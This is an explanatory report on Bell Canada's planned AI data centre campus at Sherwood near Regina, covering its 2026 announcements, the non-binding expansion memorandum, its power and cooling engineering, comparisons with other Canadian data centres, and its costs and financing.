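# Bell Canada's $50 billion data centre project near Regina, Saskatchewan

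## What was announced in September 2026, and what led up to it?

The Sherwood campus is an artificial intelligence (AI) data centre complex that Bell Canada, the country's largest communications company, is building in the Rural Municipality of Sherwood, just south of Regina, the capital of Saskatchewan. Bell announced the first 300 megawatts in March 2026, and crews are now building it. On 14 September 2026, Bell and the provincial government announced a plan to add up to 900 megawatts more. That would bring the site to 1.2 gigawatts and, by their estimate, the total capital investment to more than $50 billion (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). The expansion rests on a non-binding memorandum, and Bell says it will not start building it until it has every approval and a tenant.

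Bell announced the project in September at the first Canada Investment Summit, held in Toronto. Mirko Bibic, chief executive of Bell and of its listed parent BCE Inc., presented the plan, and Prime Minister Mark Carney and Saskatchewan Premier Scott Moe also spoke. Former prime ministers Jean Chrétien and Stephen Harper attended, according to The Canadian Press' *Bell AI data centre expansion in Sask. announced at investment summit* (2026). Carney had set a goal of $1 trillion in new investment for Canada, and hundreds of executives and asset managers came to hear about it, according to The Canadian Press' *Day one of investment summit sees billion-dollar announcements* (2026). The next day, the Prime Minister of Canada's *The first Canada Investment Summit unleashes nearly $500 billion of new investment* (2026) put the summit's total at nearly $500 billion. Politicians at such an event have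 a strong incentive to present a plan at its full eventual size.

Besides the gigawatts and the billions, Bell promised Saskatchewan a head office for Bell AI Fabric, its business of building and leasing AI data centres across Canada. Moe compared the project to the railway that Canadians built across the continent 150 years ago, and told the audience that Canada could either build such infrastructure or leave control of its data to other countries. Carney called it the largest sovereign AI infrastructure in the country. ("Sovereign" here means, roughly, under Canadian control; people use the word loosely.)

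The province, one of its ministers and Bell described the size of the investment differently. The province called it the largest private-sector capital investment in Canada's history, according to paNOW's *Bell Canada announces major Sask. AI data centre project expansion* (2026). Jeremy Harrison, the minister responsible for the province's Crown corporations, put the sum at $52 billion and called it one of the largest private investments in Saskatchewan's history, a far weaker claim. In its release that day, Bell (2026) said it expected the project to be the largest capital investment in Saskatchewan's history. It wrote that the total "could exceed $50 billion" at full build-out, including the tenants' computers and the power plants as well as Bell's own buildings. Where these accounts differ, Bell's is the best one to use. Its parent's shares trade in Toronto and New York, so securities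 law gives it a reason to word its claims carefully that a premier does not have.

### What an AI data centre does, and why its size comes in megawatts

A data centre is a building full of computers that run around the clock, along with the electrical equipment that powers them, the cooling systems that remove their heat and the fibre-optic lines that connect them to users elsewhere. Older data centres mostly store files, run websites and process payments. AI data centres do a narrower job with computers that use much more power. Their chips perform enormous numbers of multiplications at once. Companies use them to train AI models, which means adjusting a model's billions of internal numbers using huge quantities of text, images or other data, and then to run the finished models to respond to requests, which is called inference.

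A cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia AI chips draws about 120 kilowatts, while a cabinet in an ordinary data centre might draw ten. One megawatt (1,000 kilowatts) can run about eight of the AI cabinets, with almost nothing left for cooling.

A data centre's size is usually given in megawatts of power. Floor area is a poor guide to how much computing a building can do, and the number of chips goes out of date because tenants replace them every few years with chips that do more work for the same electricity. The power connection lasts longer and is usually the hardest thing to get. Megawatts also suit this project because Bell is mostly a landlord, leasing space and power to tenants who bring their own computers.

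A megawatt is a unit of power, the rate at which a site uses electricity at a given moment. Energy is the amount it uses over a stretch of time, and the usual unit for that is the megawatt-hour (MWh), one megawatt kept up for one hour. Power is to energy roughly as a car's speed is to the distance it covers:

energy (MWh) = power (MW) × time (hours)

Running at full capacity all year, a 300-megawatt site would use about 2.6 million MWh (300 MW × 8,760 hours), and a 1.2-gigawatt campus would use about 10.5 million MWh. Actual use would be lower, because no site runs at its limit all year. At an average load of 80%, for example, the larger campus would use about 8.4 million MWh. An electric kettle draws about 1.5 kilowatts, so 1.2 gigawatts is enough to run 800,000 kettles continuously.

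Power determines how many generating stations and how much transmission line have to be built, while energy determines how much fuel the stations burn and most of what the tenant pays for electricity. Engineers also rate power plants in megawatts, which can cause confusion. The "up to 900 MW of additional power" in Bell's September headline referred to both the extra demand and the gas-fired generation that is supposed to meet it.

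### From selling data centres to building them

In 2020, Bell was getting out of the data centre business. It sold 25 data centres at 13 sites to Equinix, an American company that runs data centres around the world, for about $1 billion. These were conventional facilities where businesses rent room for their servers. Large American telephone companies had made similar sales in the preceding years because they believed that specialists ran such buildings better and that the money was better spent on networks.

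The AI boom changed Bell's mind, and in late May 2025 the company launched Bell AI Fabric, a plan for six hydroelectric-powered sites in British Columbia with a total capacity of roughly 500 megawatts. The first, in Kamloops, had a capacity of 7 megawatts, and Bell planned another at Thompson Rivers University in the same city. On 29 May, industry minister Mélanie Joly and artificial intelligence minister Evan Solomon welcomed the plans of Bell and its competitor Telus in a joint statement (Government of Canada, 2025). Later in 2025, Bell announced that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with Simon Fraser University, near Vancouver, to work together on AI and supercomputing. Bell had therefore already used a memorandum of understanding, for a much smaller project, before it used one in Saskatchewan.

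On 16 March 2026, Bibic and Moe announced the 300-megawatt data centre in Sherwood, more than forty times the size of that first Kamloops site. In its release that day, Bell (2026) called it the company's largest-ever investment in Saskatchewan. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Bell goes even bigger on AI with a huge Saskatchewan data centre* that Bell would spend $1.7 billion on the building and lease it to two American AI computing companies, Cerebras and CoreWeave. Phase one therefore had tenants from the outset, unlike what was announced in September.

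Bibic confirmed that Bell chose Saskatchewan mainly because power was available there, according to the magazine Policy Options. The province's companies took on part of the work of connecting the site. The Government of Saskatchewan's *Saskatchewan Welcomes Historic Investment, New Jobs and Partnerships* (2026) lists SaskPower as building the transmission connection, SaskTel as supplying fibre and SaskEnergy as planning a new gas pipeline. SaskPower expected to finish the first stage of the connection by the end of 2026, and Harrison spoke of power reaching the site early in the new year. Bell planned to open the first stage of the data centre in the first half of 2027, according to Cartt.ca, a trade news site.

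Bell's land reservations suggested in March that the project might grow beyond 300 megawatts. Wealth Professional's *Bell to invest $1.7 billion in Saskatchewan AI data centre build* reported, citing CBC News, that Bell had already reserved neighbouring parcels for future expansion. This shows that Bell wanted the option to expand, but not that it had a 1.2-gigawatt campus in mind from the beginning.

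Things then moved quickly. Site works began on 21 April, the day after the project won approval, according to a Bell release of 4 May that ilrtoday.ca republished. On 27 August Harrison presented a provincial framework for data centres, under which new ones must be Canadian-owned and bring their own electricity, as Prisciak and Maess (2026), in *Saskatchewan says new data centres must be Canadian owned*, reported for CTV News, a broadcaster that Bell itself owns. The framework has six principles:

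- Canadian ownership and a Canadian headquarters
- data sovereignty
- local jobs and partnerships
- operating experience
- "Bring Your Own Power", meaning that a large data centre supplies its own generation beyond what the grid can spare
- a single provincial entry point for proposals, through Crown Investments Corporation (the province's holding company for its Crown corporations) and the trade ministry

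Eighteen days later, Bell and the province announced the expansion. Bell's commitments closely match the province's framework. They include Canadian control, data sovereignty, local jobs and non-grid power, and Bell said that principles like these created the conditions for an investment on this scale. The province very likely knew Bell's plans when it wrote the framework, though neither party has said that one document was drafted around the other.

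Most of the headlines used the word "quadrupling", which is accurate for the project's capacity, which would grow from 300 to 1,200 megawatts. It doesn't apply to the money, because the dollar figures measure different things. The $1.7 billion announced in March was Bell's own spending. The province's $12 billion, also from March, was an estimate of "economic value", a broader and vaguer measure, though CTV News reported it as investment. September's $50 billion is capital spending by everyone involved, across the whole campus.

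### What is firm and what is intended

On 1 October, Harrison stood in front of phase one's steel frame to show its progress, while the provincial Opposition repeated its demand that the government consult before building (Simes, 2026, *Construction of Bell Canada's AI data centre in Saskatchewan scaling up*). Bell's representatives joined him to mark the milestone and announced $1 million for mental health in the province (Brezinski, 2026, *Bell Canada marks construction milestone of Sask. AI Data Centre*). *Bell AI data centre project near Regina to quadruple in size* (Prisciak, 2026) reported that work on the 300-megawatt first phase would continue as planned even if the 900-megawatt expansion did not.

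In September 2026 Bell described the expansion as still subject to regulatory approvals. The company had a memorandum of understanding with the Government of Saskatchewan, a signed statement of what the two hope to do together. The memorandum is non-binding, so either side can drop the expansion without breaking a contract. Bell did not name the federal government as a signatory, although Carney was prominent on the day of the announcement.

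According to Bell's release, the company would develop up to 900 megawatts in phases, as customers commit, and partners would develop gas-fired power generation to supply the expansion. The plan is subject to commercial agreements, permits, approvals and any applicable environmental assessments. Because "up to" sets no minimum, an expansion of 200 megawatts would also be consistent with the memorandum. Bell gave no dates for starting or finishing construction.

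The head office is harder to classify. *Bell to expand AI Fabric data centre facility in Saskatchewan*, from the trade publication Telecompaper, lists it among the terms of the memorandum, as something Bell "would" do. Bell wrote that it "will" establish the office, without mentioning customers or permits, but included the plan among the forward-looking statements on which it warns investors not to rely. A head office costs far less than a gigawatt of data centre, and Bell could open one without expanding at all, but on the published wording it is still an intention like the rest.

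Bell's plainest statement that the expansion is not a done deal is on *Sherwood AI Campus*, its web page for local residents, which has information from September 2026. The company says it must have all approvals and a commercial agreement with a tenant before it starts construction.

Both conditions are necessary, but Bell has not committed to build if they are met. It could still decide that the price of gas turbines or of borrowing makes the project unattractive. The second condition calls for "a tenant", in the singular. Together with the promise to build in phases, this suggests that one customer could be enough to start a first stage before Bell finds customers for the remaining megawatts. Friesen (2026), in *Bell's Saskatchewan AI expansion rests on a memorandum*, lists power alongside customers and approvals as something the expansion still needs. That seems right, because a tenant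 is unlikely to sign for computing capacity without knowing where its electricity will come from and when.

Bell also warns in its investor release that "there can be no assurance that the expansion will occur". Listed companies attach similar warnings to nearly every plan they publish, so the specific risks Bell named are more informative. They include customer demand and Bell's ability to reach commercial agreements on acceptable terms, both of which Bell already had for phase one when it announced that phase.

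In September, paNOW reported that the provincial government had "approved" the expansion under its new framework, but Bell's page for residents still describes the expansion as subject to regulatory approvals. Both can be true if the framework is a first screening, in which the province decides whose proposals it will consider and on what principles. In that case, passing it gave Bell the province's political backing but not permission to build.

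## What is being built, and would it be Canada's largest data centre?

Phase one of the Sherwood campus covers 160 acres (65 hectares), a square of former farmland about half a mile on each side. The site is just beyond Regina's southern edge, by Old 16 Road and Park Street. The plan has four data halls, an administration building and two empty pads for later buildings, according to Baxtel's *Bell*, an entry in an online directory of data centres. Each data hall is a separate building that houses computers. The two tenants, Cerebras and CoreWeave, get two halls each.

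The first building covers about 90,000 square feet, roughly the size of a Canadian football field with its end zones. In March, the Government of Saskatchewan gave that figure for the whole development, which is much larger. An earlier version of Baxtel's *Bell* put all of phase one at about 501,000 square feet, with more than 300 parking stalls. The plans also include a 35-acre commercial parcel next door, where the University of Regina might use waste heat from the computers to warm a greenhouse.

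Bird Construction leads the building work. In May, Bell made the company its preferred construction partner for a multi-year programme across Canada, according to RTTNews' *Bell Canada Expands AI Infrastructure With New Saskatchewan Data Centre Partners*. Bird would therefore be the obvious builder for the expansion too. Hipperson Construction of Regina managed the early works, and Soletanche Bachy installed the piles, the columns that carry a building's weight down to firm ground. The building parts come from a factory in Brandon, Manitoba, according to Bell Canada's *Bell Engages Saskatchewan Contractors for Early Phases of 300MW AI Data Centre* (2026). The same supplier serves several of Bell's AI sites. Using factory-made parts has probably helped the halls go up quickly.

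Crews began clearing the ground and load-testing piles on 21 April, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Vice-President's response*. By 6 August they had finished piling and were putting up steel, BCE (2026) told investors on its quarterly call. Curtis Millen, BCE's chief financial officer, said the company had ordered the vast majority of the equipment, with penalties for late delivery. Those orders are better evidence about the opening date than the steel frames, because transformers and switchgear often take longer to arrive than a data hall takes to build.

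Brezinski reported that more than 500 people were working on the site on 1 October and preparing to fit out the first building. According to Baxtel, they finished framing three of the four halls that month and started on the interior of the first.

Bell has promised to open the first hall in the first half of 2027. On the August call, Bibic declined to name months but said the halls would follow one another roughly a quarter apart, and that all four would be earning full revenue by the end of 2027. At that pace, the last hall would open about nine months after the first, so meeting the year-end target would require the first to open by about the end of March and the second by about the end of June. Baxtel's timeline also has two halls opening in the first half of the year. If the first hall slips to the end of June, Bell would have to open the other three about two months apart to meet its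 target.

### Nine more buildings to the south

The first detailed description of the expansion came from documents that the Rural Municipality of Sherwood released for a special council meeting on 7 October. *Site plan for Bell AI data centre expansion near Regina revealed* (Smith, 2026) reported that the land lies east and south of phase one and extends to the Highway 1 bypass. The land covers 895 acres, more than five times the area of phase one, and the council must rezone it before Bell can build.

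Bell's application proposes up to nine more data centre buildings, to be built from 2027 through 2030 or later. Each would be one storey and about 10 metres high, behind 4-metre landscaped earth banks. The only access would be by road through the existing phase one campus. Bell's application puts the gas-fired power plant off this land, "at a location further from Regina".

The application lists six buildings in the original plan, while most descriptions of phase one mention four halls, probably because the application includes the two spare pads. Phase one's 300 megawatts come to 75 megawatts per hall. Nine new buildings would need to average 100 megawatts each to add 900 megawatts, so they would have to be bigger than the first four or more densely packed. If Bell also built on the two spare pads and counted them towards the expansion, the average would fall to about 82 megawatts, close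 to that of the halls it is building now.

The buildings would cover little of the site. Phase one averages about 125,000 square feet per hall, and nine buildings of that size would cover 26 acres. At double the size, they would cover 52 acres, about 6% of the site. Roads, substations, cooling equipment, drainage ponds and earth banks would take up more land, but that leaves a lot of open ground, and Bell says much of it will stay in crop. Bell may want the extra land as a buffer against noise or as room for more buildings, since the application's limit of nine applies only to this plan.

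Construction may not start in 2027, which is only the earliest year given in a planning application for land that Bell did not yet own. Its purchase agreements depended on the rezoning and on approval from the Farm Land Security Board, the provincial body that oversees who may own farmland. Bell also has a rule that it will not build without a tenant. The application describes nine buildings over about four years, or two or three a year, which is slower than the four halls Bell hopes to deliver in 2027.

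### From the substation to the chip

Phase one is conveniently located across Park Street from SaskPower's Regina South substation. Bell is building a private substation that connects beside it, according to Baxtel, and SaskPower does not need to build a new transmission substation. SaskPower supplies the campus through a dedicated industrial feed.

Transmission lines carry electricity at more than 100,000 volts, because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current and therefore loses less of it as heat in the wires. Chips run at around one volt. Most of the electrical equipment in a data centre exists to get from one to the other without interruption. In a typical design the steps are:

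1. Large transformers at the campus substation lower the voltage to some tens of thousands of volts, and cables carry the power to each hall.
2. Smaller transformers beside the hall lower it again, to a few hundred volts.
3. Batteries stand ready to carry the computers through the seconds between a power failure and the start of the backup generators.
4. Power supplies in or near each cabinet turn alternating current into direct current.
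5. Regulators next to each chip bring the voltage down to what the chip can use.

Phase one will have gas-fired generators on site. The Government of Saskatchewan said in March that they would cover the data centre's peak demand as well as provide backup power, so they may run even when the grid is working normally.

Almost all the electricity that reaches a chip turns into heat, which the building has to remove as fast as the chips produce it. Air does this poorly when a single cabinet gives off as much heat as dozens of household heaters, so AI data centres increasingly press metal plates against the chips and pump liquid through the plates. The liquid carries the heat to outdoor equipment that works like a car's radiator, where fans blow air across the pipes, and then returns to the chips. Bell says it will fill its sealed circuit once, and that cooling will use no municipal water.

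Cold weather makes this cheaper. *Alberta's AI data centres*, a promotional Government of Alberta site that explains the engineering well, cites Nvidia's statement that its newest liquid-cooled systems run warm enough for outdoor air to cool them in a suitable climate, even through an Alberta summer. Regina's summers are a little hotter than Edmonton's but its winters are just as cold, so Bell should be able to rely on pumps and fans for most of the year. It would need refrigeration, which uses much more power, mainly on hot afternoons, and how much would depend on the temperature the tenants' equipment can tolerate.

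### Power usage effectiveness

Engineers measure this overhead with a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total power entering the site ÷ power reaching the computers

A perfect site would have a PUE of 1.0, with every watt going to computing. Baxtel lists phase one at 1.3, which means that for every 1.3 megawatts coming in, 1 megawatt would reach the computers and 0.3, or about 23% of the total, would go to cooling, electrical losses, lighting and offices. The Alberta government says cooling can take up to 40% of a data centre's electricity, which would mean a PUE of at least 1.67, so 1.3 is decent but not outstanding.

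A site with a low PUE can still use a lot of electricity and do little useful work with it. A data centre full of old, slow chips can have as low a PUE as one full of new ones. PUE is also usually averaged over a year, while the power connection has to be large enough for the hour of highest demand in summer.

### How many chips could it run?

The two tenants are known for different hardware. CoreWeave built its business on Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw video game images but also suit AI. Cerebras makes its own processors.

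Chipmakers print many copies of a circuit onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cut the disc into separate chips. AI companies then spend a great deal of money wiring thousands of those chips back together, because a large model does not fit on one. Cerebras leaves most of the wafer in one piece. In its share prospectus, Cerebras compares its WSE-3 processor with Nvidia's B200:

| | Cerebras WSE-3 | Nvidia B200 |
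|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 46,225 mm² | about 1,600 mm² |
| Transistors | 4 trillion | 208 billion |

The Cerebras processor is a square about 21.5 centimetres on each side, with roughly 29 times the silicon and 19 times the transistors. Its main advantage is in moving data. For each word of an answer, a model's stored numbers have to travel from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, which often takes longer than the arithmetic itself. A GPU keeps most of those numbers in separate memory chips beside the processor. Cerebras spreads memory across the wafer, next to the circuits that use it, so the data travels a much shorter distance. But memory on the wafer is scarce, so a large model has to be split across several wafers.

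Cerebras says its newer system, the CS-4, answers individual users up to 30 times faster than GPU-based alternatives on one openly available model, according to the research firm Sacra. The company's comparison measures speed for one user, not total output per megawatt, which matters more to whoever pays for the electricity. Cerebras began shipping the CS-4 in the third quarter of 2026, so halls that open in 2027 could get either generation.

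For GPUs, a rough count needs only the site's power, its PUE and the power each accelerator uses. (An accelerator is any chip built to speed up AI calculations.)

number of accelerators = site power ÷ (PUE × power per accelerator)

If phase one's 300 megawatts is everything the site draws, about 231 megawatts reaches the computers at a PUE of 1.3. That is enough for about 115,000 accelerators if each needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the ordinary processors, networking and storage. On the same assumptions, the 1.2-gigawatt campus could run about 460,000.

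The figure of 2 kilowatts per chip is an assumption, and probably a slightly cautious one for the current generation. Nvidia's 120-kilowatt cabinet holds 72 chips, so it uses about 1.67 kilowatts per chip, including the cabinet's other electronics. At that rate, phase one could run about 138,000 chips. But equipment outside the cabinet also needs power, and each generation of chips has tended to draw more than the last, so 2 kilowatts is reasonable for halls that will fill up during 2027.

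The bigger uncertainty is what the 300 megawatts measures. Several descriptions tie it to the grid, which suggests that it is the site's total power draw. Bell tells neighbours that SaskPower supplies "the first 300 MW", and Policy Options describes the site as drawing 300 megawatts from the provincial grid. The Logic, a business news site, compares the figure with total demand on SaskPower, of which it is about a tenth.

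Bell's figures for investors, however, suggest that Sherwood's 300 megawatts excludes cooling. In August BCE put its contracted AI capacity at about 335 megawatts. Bell Canada's *AI Fabric* lists sites at Mission Flats in Kamloops (7 megawatts), Merritt (13) and Winnipeg (14). Subtracting these leaves almost exactly 300 for Sherwood, so Bell counts the full 300 as capacity that tenants have contracted for. Data centre landlords usually lease by the power available to the tenant's own computers, with cooling on top. On that basis the whole site would draw about 390 megawatts at its limit, and on-site gas generation for "peak operational demand" would make sense.

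Total draw is still the more likely meaning, because the accounts of the physical supply agree on it. The table shows how much difference the meaning makes.

| If the stated size means | Power for computers | Accelerators at 2 kW | Accelerators at 1.67 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total draw, phase one (300 MW) | 231 MW | 115,000 | 138,000 |
| Computing load, phase one (300 MW) | 300 MW | 150,000 | 180,000 |
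| Total draw, full campus (1.2 GW) | 923 MW | 460,000 | 550,000 |
| Computing load, full campus (1.2 GW) | 1,200 MW | 600,000 | 720,000 |

None of these is a forecast of what will be installed, because Cerebras will presumably fill its two halls with its own machines. Each of its wafer-sized processors, with the system around it, uses somewhat more than 20 kilowatts. If the two halls take half the available power, they could run about 5,000 of these processors or nearly 60,000 GPUs. Chip counts are therefore a poor way to compare data centres that use different hardware.

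### Is it the largest in Canada?

People have called the project Canada's largest data centre, or one of the largest, since the day Bell announced it. In March Harrison said it would be the largest facility of its kind in Canada once power reached the site. Hemmadi wrote more carefully that it was likely to be one of the largest. In May Dan Rink, the president of Bell AI Fabric, called it Canada's largest purpose-built AI data centre. After the September announcement, people made the claim about the bigger campus instead, as in the headline of Hale (2026), *New $50 billion buildout investment will build Canada's largest data center*. Whether any of these claims is right depends on whether one counts data centres that are operating, under construction or only announced.

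Sherwood isn't operating yet, so it doesn't belong in the first group. If Bell divides the power evenly among its four halls, the first would have about 75 megawatts, almost three times the 26 megawatts planned for Bell's next-largest AI site, at Thompson Rivers University in Kamloops. With all four halls open at the end of 2027, Sherwood could well be the largest AI data centre operating in Canada.

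A bigger data centre is already under construction in Sturgeon County, north of Edmonton. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced it on 8 July 2026 as its first in Canada. According to the Government of Alberta, it has a 970-megawatt grid connection, 1,750 acres of land and 2.9 million square feet of planned floor space. That is more than three times the power of Sherwood's phase one and nearly six times the floor area. The ratios differ because Bell plans to fit more power into each square foot. Rink's claim may have been fair in May, but Meta's announcement has since made it out of date.

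Meta plans to build in two phases, according to Invest Alberta's *Meta makes one of the largest private-sector investments in Canadian history*, and the 970 megawatts covers both. One could therefore defend the claim by comparing Bell's 300 megawatts with Meta's first phase alone. But if the two phases are roughly equal, the first is still well over 300 megawatts. Meta also has approval for the whole grid connection, while Bell's further 900 megawatts have no tenant and no power plant.

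At full size, the Sherwood campus would be larger than Meta's, at 1,200 megawatts compared with about 970. The September headlines were based on this comparison, but the full-size Sherwood campus is a plan that might not happen, while Meta's builders have broken ground. Meta's campus could also grow. The Alberta government says on-site generation there could eventually reach about 1,800 megawatts.

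Wonder Valley, a data centre proposed for a site near Grande Prairie, Alberta, would be much larger than Sherwood's full campus. The investor Kevin O'Leary proposed it in late 2024, at up to 7.5 gigawatts. Sherwood's full campus would be larger than two other projects planned in Alberta. Synapse Data Center has proposed a 1-gigawatt, $10 billion project at Olds, between Calgary and Edmonton, according to the Government of Alberta's list of major projects. In May 2025, Rocky View County's council agreed to start planning for a data centre complex by the developer Kineticor, with a 900-megawatt power plant, according to the county's *Council Decisions* (2025).

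| Project | Size | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Bell, Sherwood phase one | 300 MW | Under construction |
| Bell, Sherwood full campus | up to 1,200 MW | 300 MW under construction, the rest subject to approvals and a tenant |
| Meta, Sturgeon County | about 970 MW of grid connection | Under construction, in two phases |
| Synapse, Olds | 1,000 MW | Proposed |
| Kineticor, Rocky View County | 900 MW power plant | Early planning in May 2025 |
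| Wonder Valley, near Grande Prairie | up to 7,500 MW | Proposed in 2024 |

These numbers are not perfectly comparable, since some are for a grid connection, one is for a power plant and others are round figures from a developer, but the order is clear enough. Meta's campus is the largest under construction, and Wonder Valley is the largest of these proposals. That leaves Sherwood with a reasonable chance of being the largest in operation for a while from late 2027.

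A capacity of 1.2 gigawatts is large by international standards but no longer exceptional. The developer Crusoe announced in March 2025 that its campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle leases to supply OpenAI, would reach the same capacity with eight buildings.

A narrower version of the claim holds up better. A Canadian Press photo caption published with Simes's report on 1 October said the project was expected to be the largest Canadian-owned data centre in the country. That excludes Meta, and it seems right for the 300 megawatts under construction, given that Bell's other AI sites range from 7 to 26 megawatts. The Canadian ownership applies to the land and buildings, while two American companies will own the computers in phase one.

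## What makes up the $50 billion, and who would pay it?

The computers that Cerebras and CoreWeave will own also account for most of the money. In March, Bibic told the business news channel BNN Bloomberg that the $12 billion for phase one combines $1.7 billion from Bell with roughly $10 billion of hardware that the two tenants will install, according to Policy Options. Bell's share pays for the land, buildings, power equipment, cooling and fibre connection. The tenants' hardware makes up about 85% of the combined $11.7 billion.

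People have also described the $12 billion in ways that don't fit this breakdown. At the March news conference in Regina, Bibic said the project would bring about $12 billion in revenue to the province's economy, Wealth Professional reported. Don Ross, who runs George Gordon First Nation's development company, said the First Nation should have a chance to compete for all of it. But local businesses can compete for a good part of Bell's $1.7 billion and very little of the other $10 billion, which will mostly go to companies that design and make chips and servers elsewhere.

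The $10 billion is also uncertain because Cerebras makes its own processors. A company that installs its own machines pays what they cost to make, which may be much less than the price it would charge a customer. It isn't clear whether Bibic was counting the manufacturing cost or the sale price.

### From $12 billion to $50 billion

Phase one's $11.7 billion for 0.3 gigawatts comes to $39 billion per gigawatt. The figures for the whole campus are slightly higher.

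| Estimate | Capacity | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Phase one, $11.7 billion | 0.3 GW | $39 billion |
| Bell, more than $50 billion | 1.2 GW | $42 billion |
| Harrison, $52 billion | 1.2 GW | $43 billion |
| Federal government, up to $52.5 billion | 1.2 GW | $44 billion |

The three larger estimates are so close that they probably come from the same calculation. They also seem to include phase one, although paNOW reported that Harrison called the project a "$52-billion expansion". If the $52 billion paid for only the additional 900 megawatts, each gigawatt would cost $58 billion, almost 50% more than in phase one. The new power plant could not explain a gap that large. Bell's own figure is for the "full buildout" of a 1.2-gigawatt hub, which also suggests that phase one is included.

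Bell's $50 billion includes the gas-fired power plant. Bell has not published a breakdown, but scaling up phase one gives a rough idea. At phase one's rate, 1.2 gigawatts of buildings and computers would cost $46.8 billion, leaving $3.2 billion. That is roughly enough for the 900-megawatt gas plant, which would cost $2.7 billion at $3 million per megawatt, a reasonable assumption for a new plant in North America.

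| Part of the full campus | Who would pay | Rough cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Tenants | $40 billion | 80% |
| Land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | Bell | $6.8 billion | 14% |
| Gas-fired power plant | Bell's power partners | $3.2 billion | 6% |

This estimate doesn't include replacing the chips. The buildings should last for decades, and a campus that stayed busy for 20 years might go through three or four sets of computers. Even one replacement at today's prices would add another $40 billion. The $50 billion is therefore best read as the cost of filling the campus once. Tenants could spend far more over the campus's lifetime, or they could decide that a second set wasn't worth buying.

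### Is that a normal price?

Bell's estimate for the whole campus is almost identical, per gigawatt, to the expected cost of data centres worldwide. In *Inside Bell’s all-Canadian plan to power the country’s AI future*, Hemmadi (2026) cites the real estate broker JLL, which expects the industry to spend US$3 trillion to add about 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. That is US$30 billion per gigawatt, or about C$42 billion at 71 US cents to the Canadian dollar. Hemmadi also cites a federal Innovation Department analysis with a lower figure for AI data centres, up to $33.5 million per megawatt, or $33.5 billion per gigawatt.

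In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a much higher figure of US$50 billion to US$60 billion per gigawatt ($70 billion to $85 billion). At that price, a 1.2-gigawatt campus would cost at least $85 billion. Huang sells the most expensive part and was describing sites full of Nvidia's newest systems, so his figure is probably too high for a campus where Cerebras takes half the halls. But the expansion's tenants would be buying chips in 2028 or later, and nobody knows what those will cost, so the $50 billion could as easily be too low as too high.

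The split between the building and the computers is more unusual. In the federal analysis, computing equipment makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost, which leaves about $12 million per megawatt for everything else. Hemmadi calculated that Bell is spending only $5.6 million per megawatt, well below industry estimates even when those exclude the chips. Bell replied that a specific project is hard to compare with an average, and that it has found ways to keep costs down, such as standard designs and prefabricated parts.

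Those savings are real, and the substation across the road must also help, but they seem unlikely to halve the cost of a building. The tenants may be paying for some of the equipment inside the halls that a landlord would normally provide. Their hardware comes to about $33 million per megawatt, 50% more than the federal analysis would suggest, which could reflect that extra equipment or a rise in chip prices.

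The buildings for the 900-megawatt expansion would cost Bell about $5.1 billion at phase one's price per megawatt, or nearly $11 billion at $12 million per megawatt.

### How Bell is paying for phase one

Bell told investors in March that it would spend $1.3 billion of phase one's $1.7 billion in 2026, and that prepayments and set-up fees from customers would offset $400 million, according to iPhone in Canada's *Bell to Build $1.7 Billion AI Data Centre in Saskatchewan*. The tenants are in effect lending Bell part of the construction cost, which leaves Bell to fund about $1.3 billion over the whole of phase one.

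In return, BCE expects phase one to bring in about $500 million of revenue a year once all four halls are running, according to *BCE (BCE) Status update summary* (2026), Quartr's account of the company's investor call on 16 March. About $400 million of that would be EBITDA, which is profit before interest, taxes and the gradual write-down of buildings and equipment. More than $250 million would be free cash flow, the cash left after a company has paid its running costs, interest, taxes and capital spending.

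BCE put the internal rate of return at about 20%. This is the yearly rate, r, at which a project's future income is worth exactly what the project cost. BCE's method isn't public, but a simple version with its own numbers comes out almost the same. Suppose Bell spends $1.7 billion, receives $400 million a year for ten years, and then has a building worth nothing:

1.7 = 0.4/(1 + r) + 0.4/(1 + r)² + … + 0.4/(1 + r)¹⁰

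Bell's return would be 19.6% before tax. If the tenants stopped paying after five years and Bell found no one to replace them, the return would fall to about 6%. If they renewed after ten years, it would exceed 20%. Most of Bell's risk therefore depends on how long the tenants keep paying.

BCE has tried to limit that risk through its contracts, which according to Quartr are long-term and non-cancellable, protect Bell against inflation, and pass the cost of electricity on to the tenants. Hemmadi found a securities filing in which Cerebras reported signing a ten-year data centre lease in Canada in March, worth US$2.2 billion. Bell would not comment on the details. If that is the Sherwood lease, it comes to about $310 million a year for up to 160 megawatts. This is somewhat more than Cerebras's share of the $500 million in revenue. Rents that rise with inflation would account for the difference.

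Ben Beveridge, a Saskatchewan policy consultant, warned in Policy Options that most of the $12 billion would leave with the tenants and that no public term requires them to stay. His warning is compatible with what BCE told investors, because a non-cancellable lease obliges a tenant to keep paying rent but not necessarily to keep its computers in Saskatchewan or buy new ones. The contracts may protect Bell's $1.7 billion quite well as long as the tenants can pay, but they may do little to guarantee the other $10 billion.

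Bibic has said that the Saskatchewan government is putting no public money into the data centre. That is true of the building itself, but provincial Crown corporations are working on its power, fibre and gas connections, and neither the $1.7 billion nor the $10 billion appears to cover that work.

### Could BCE afford the expansion?

BCE raised its financial targets when it announced phase one. It now aims for $2 billion of revenue from AI-powered services in 2028, up from $1.5 billion, and for total revenue growth of 2% to 4.5% a year between 2025 and 2028. BCE's overall sales have barely grown, so the Saskatchewan project makes a large difference to its outlook. Hemmadi reported that the project added half a percentage point to the company's expected yearly revenue growth and a full point to its earnings growth.

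In the third quarter of 2026, BCE's capital spending was already up 49% from a year earlier, at $1.33 billion, mostly for Bell AI Fabric and for Ziply Fiber, its American internet business, according to TeleSemana's *BCE aumenta 2,2 por ciento sus ingresos* (2026). Free cash flow fell 15% to $854 million, even though the business generated more cash than the year before.

BCE still expects free cash flow of $2.1 billion to $2.3 billion for 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *BCE Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). Its dividend of $1.75 a year on about 933 million shares costs $1.63 billion, leaving roughly $470 million to $670 million. BCE also expects interest expense of nearly $1.9 billion this year, and it has promised to reduce its net debt to 3.5 times yearly EBITDA by the end of 2027. If EBITDA continued at its third-quarter rate, that would be about $39 billion.

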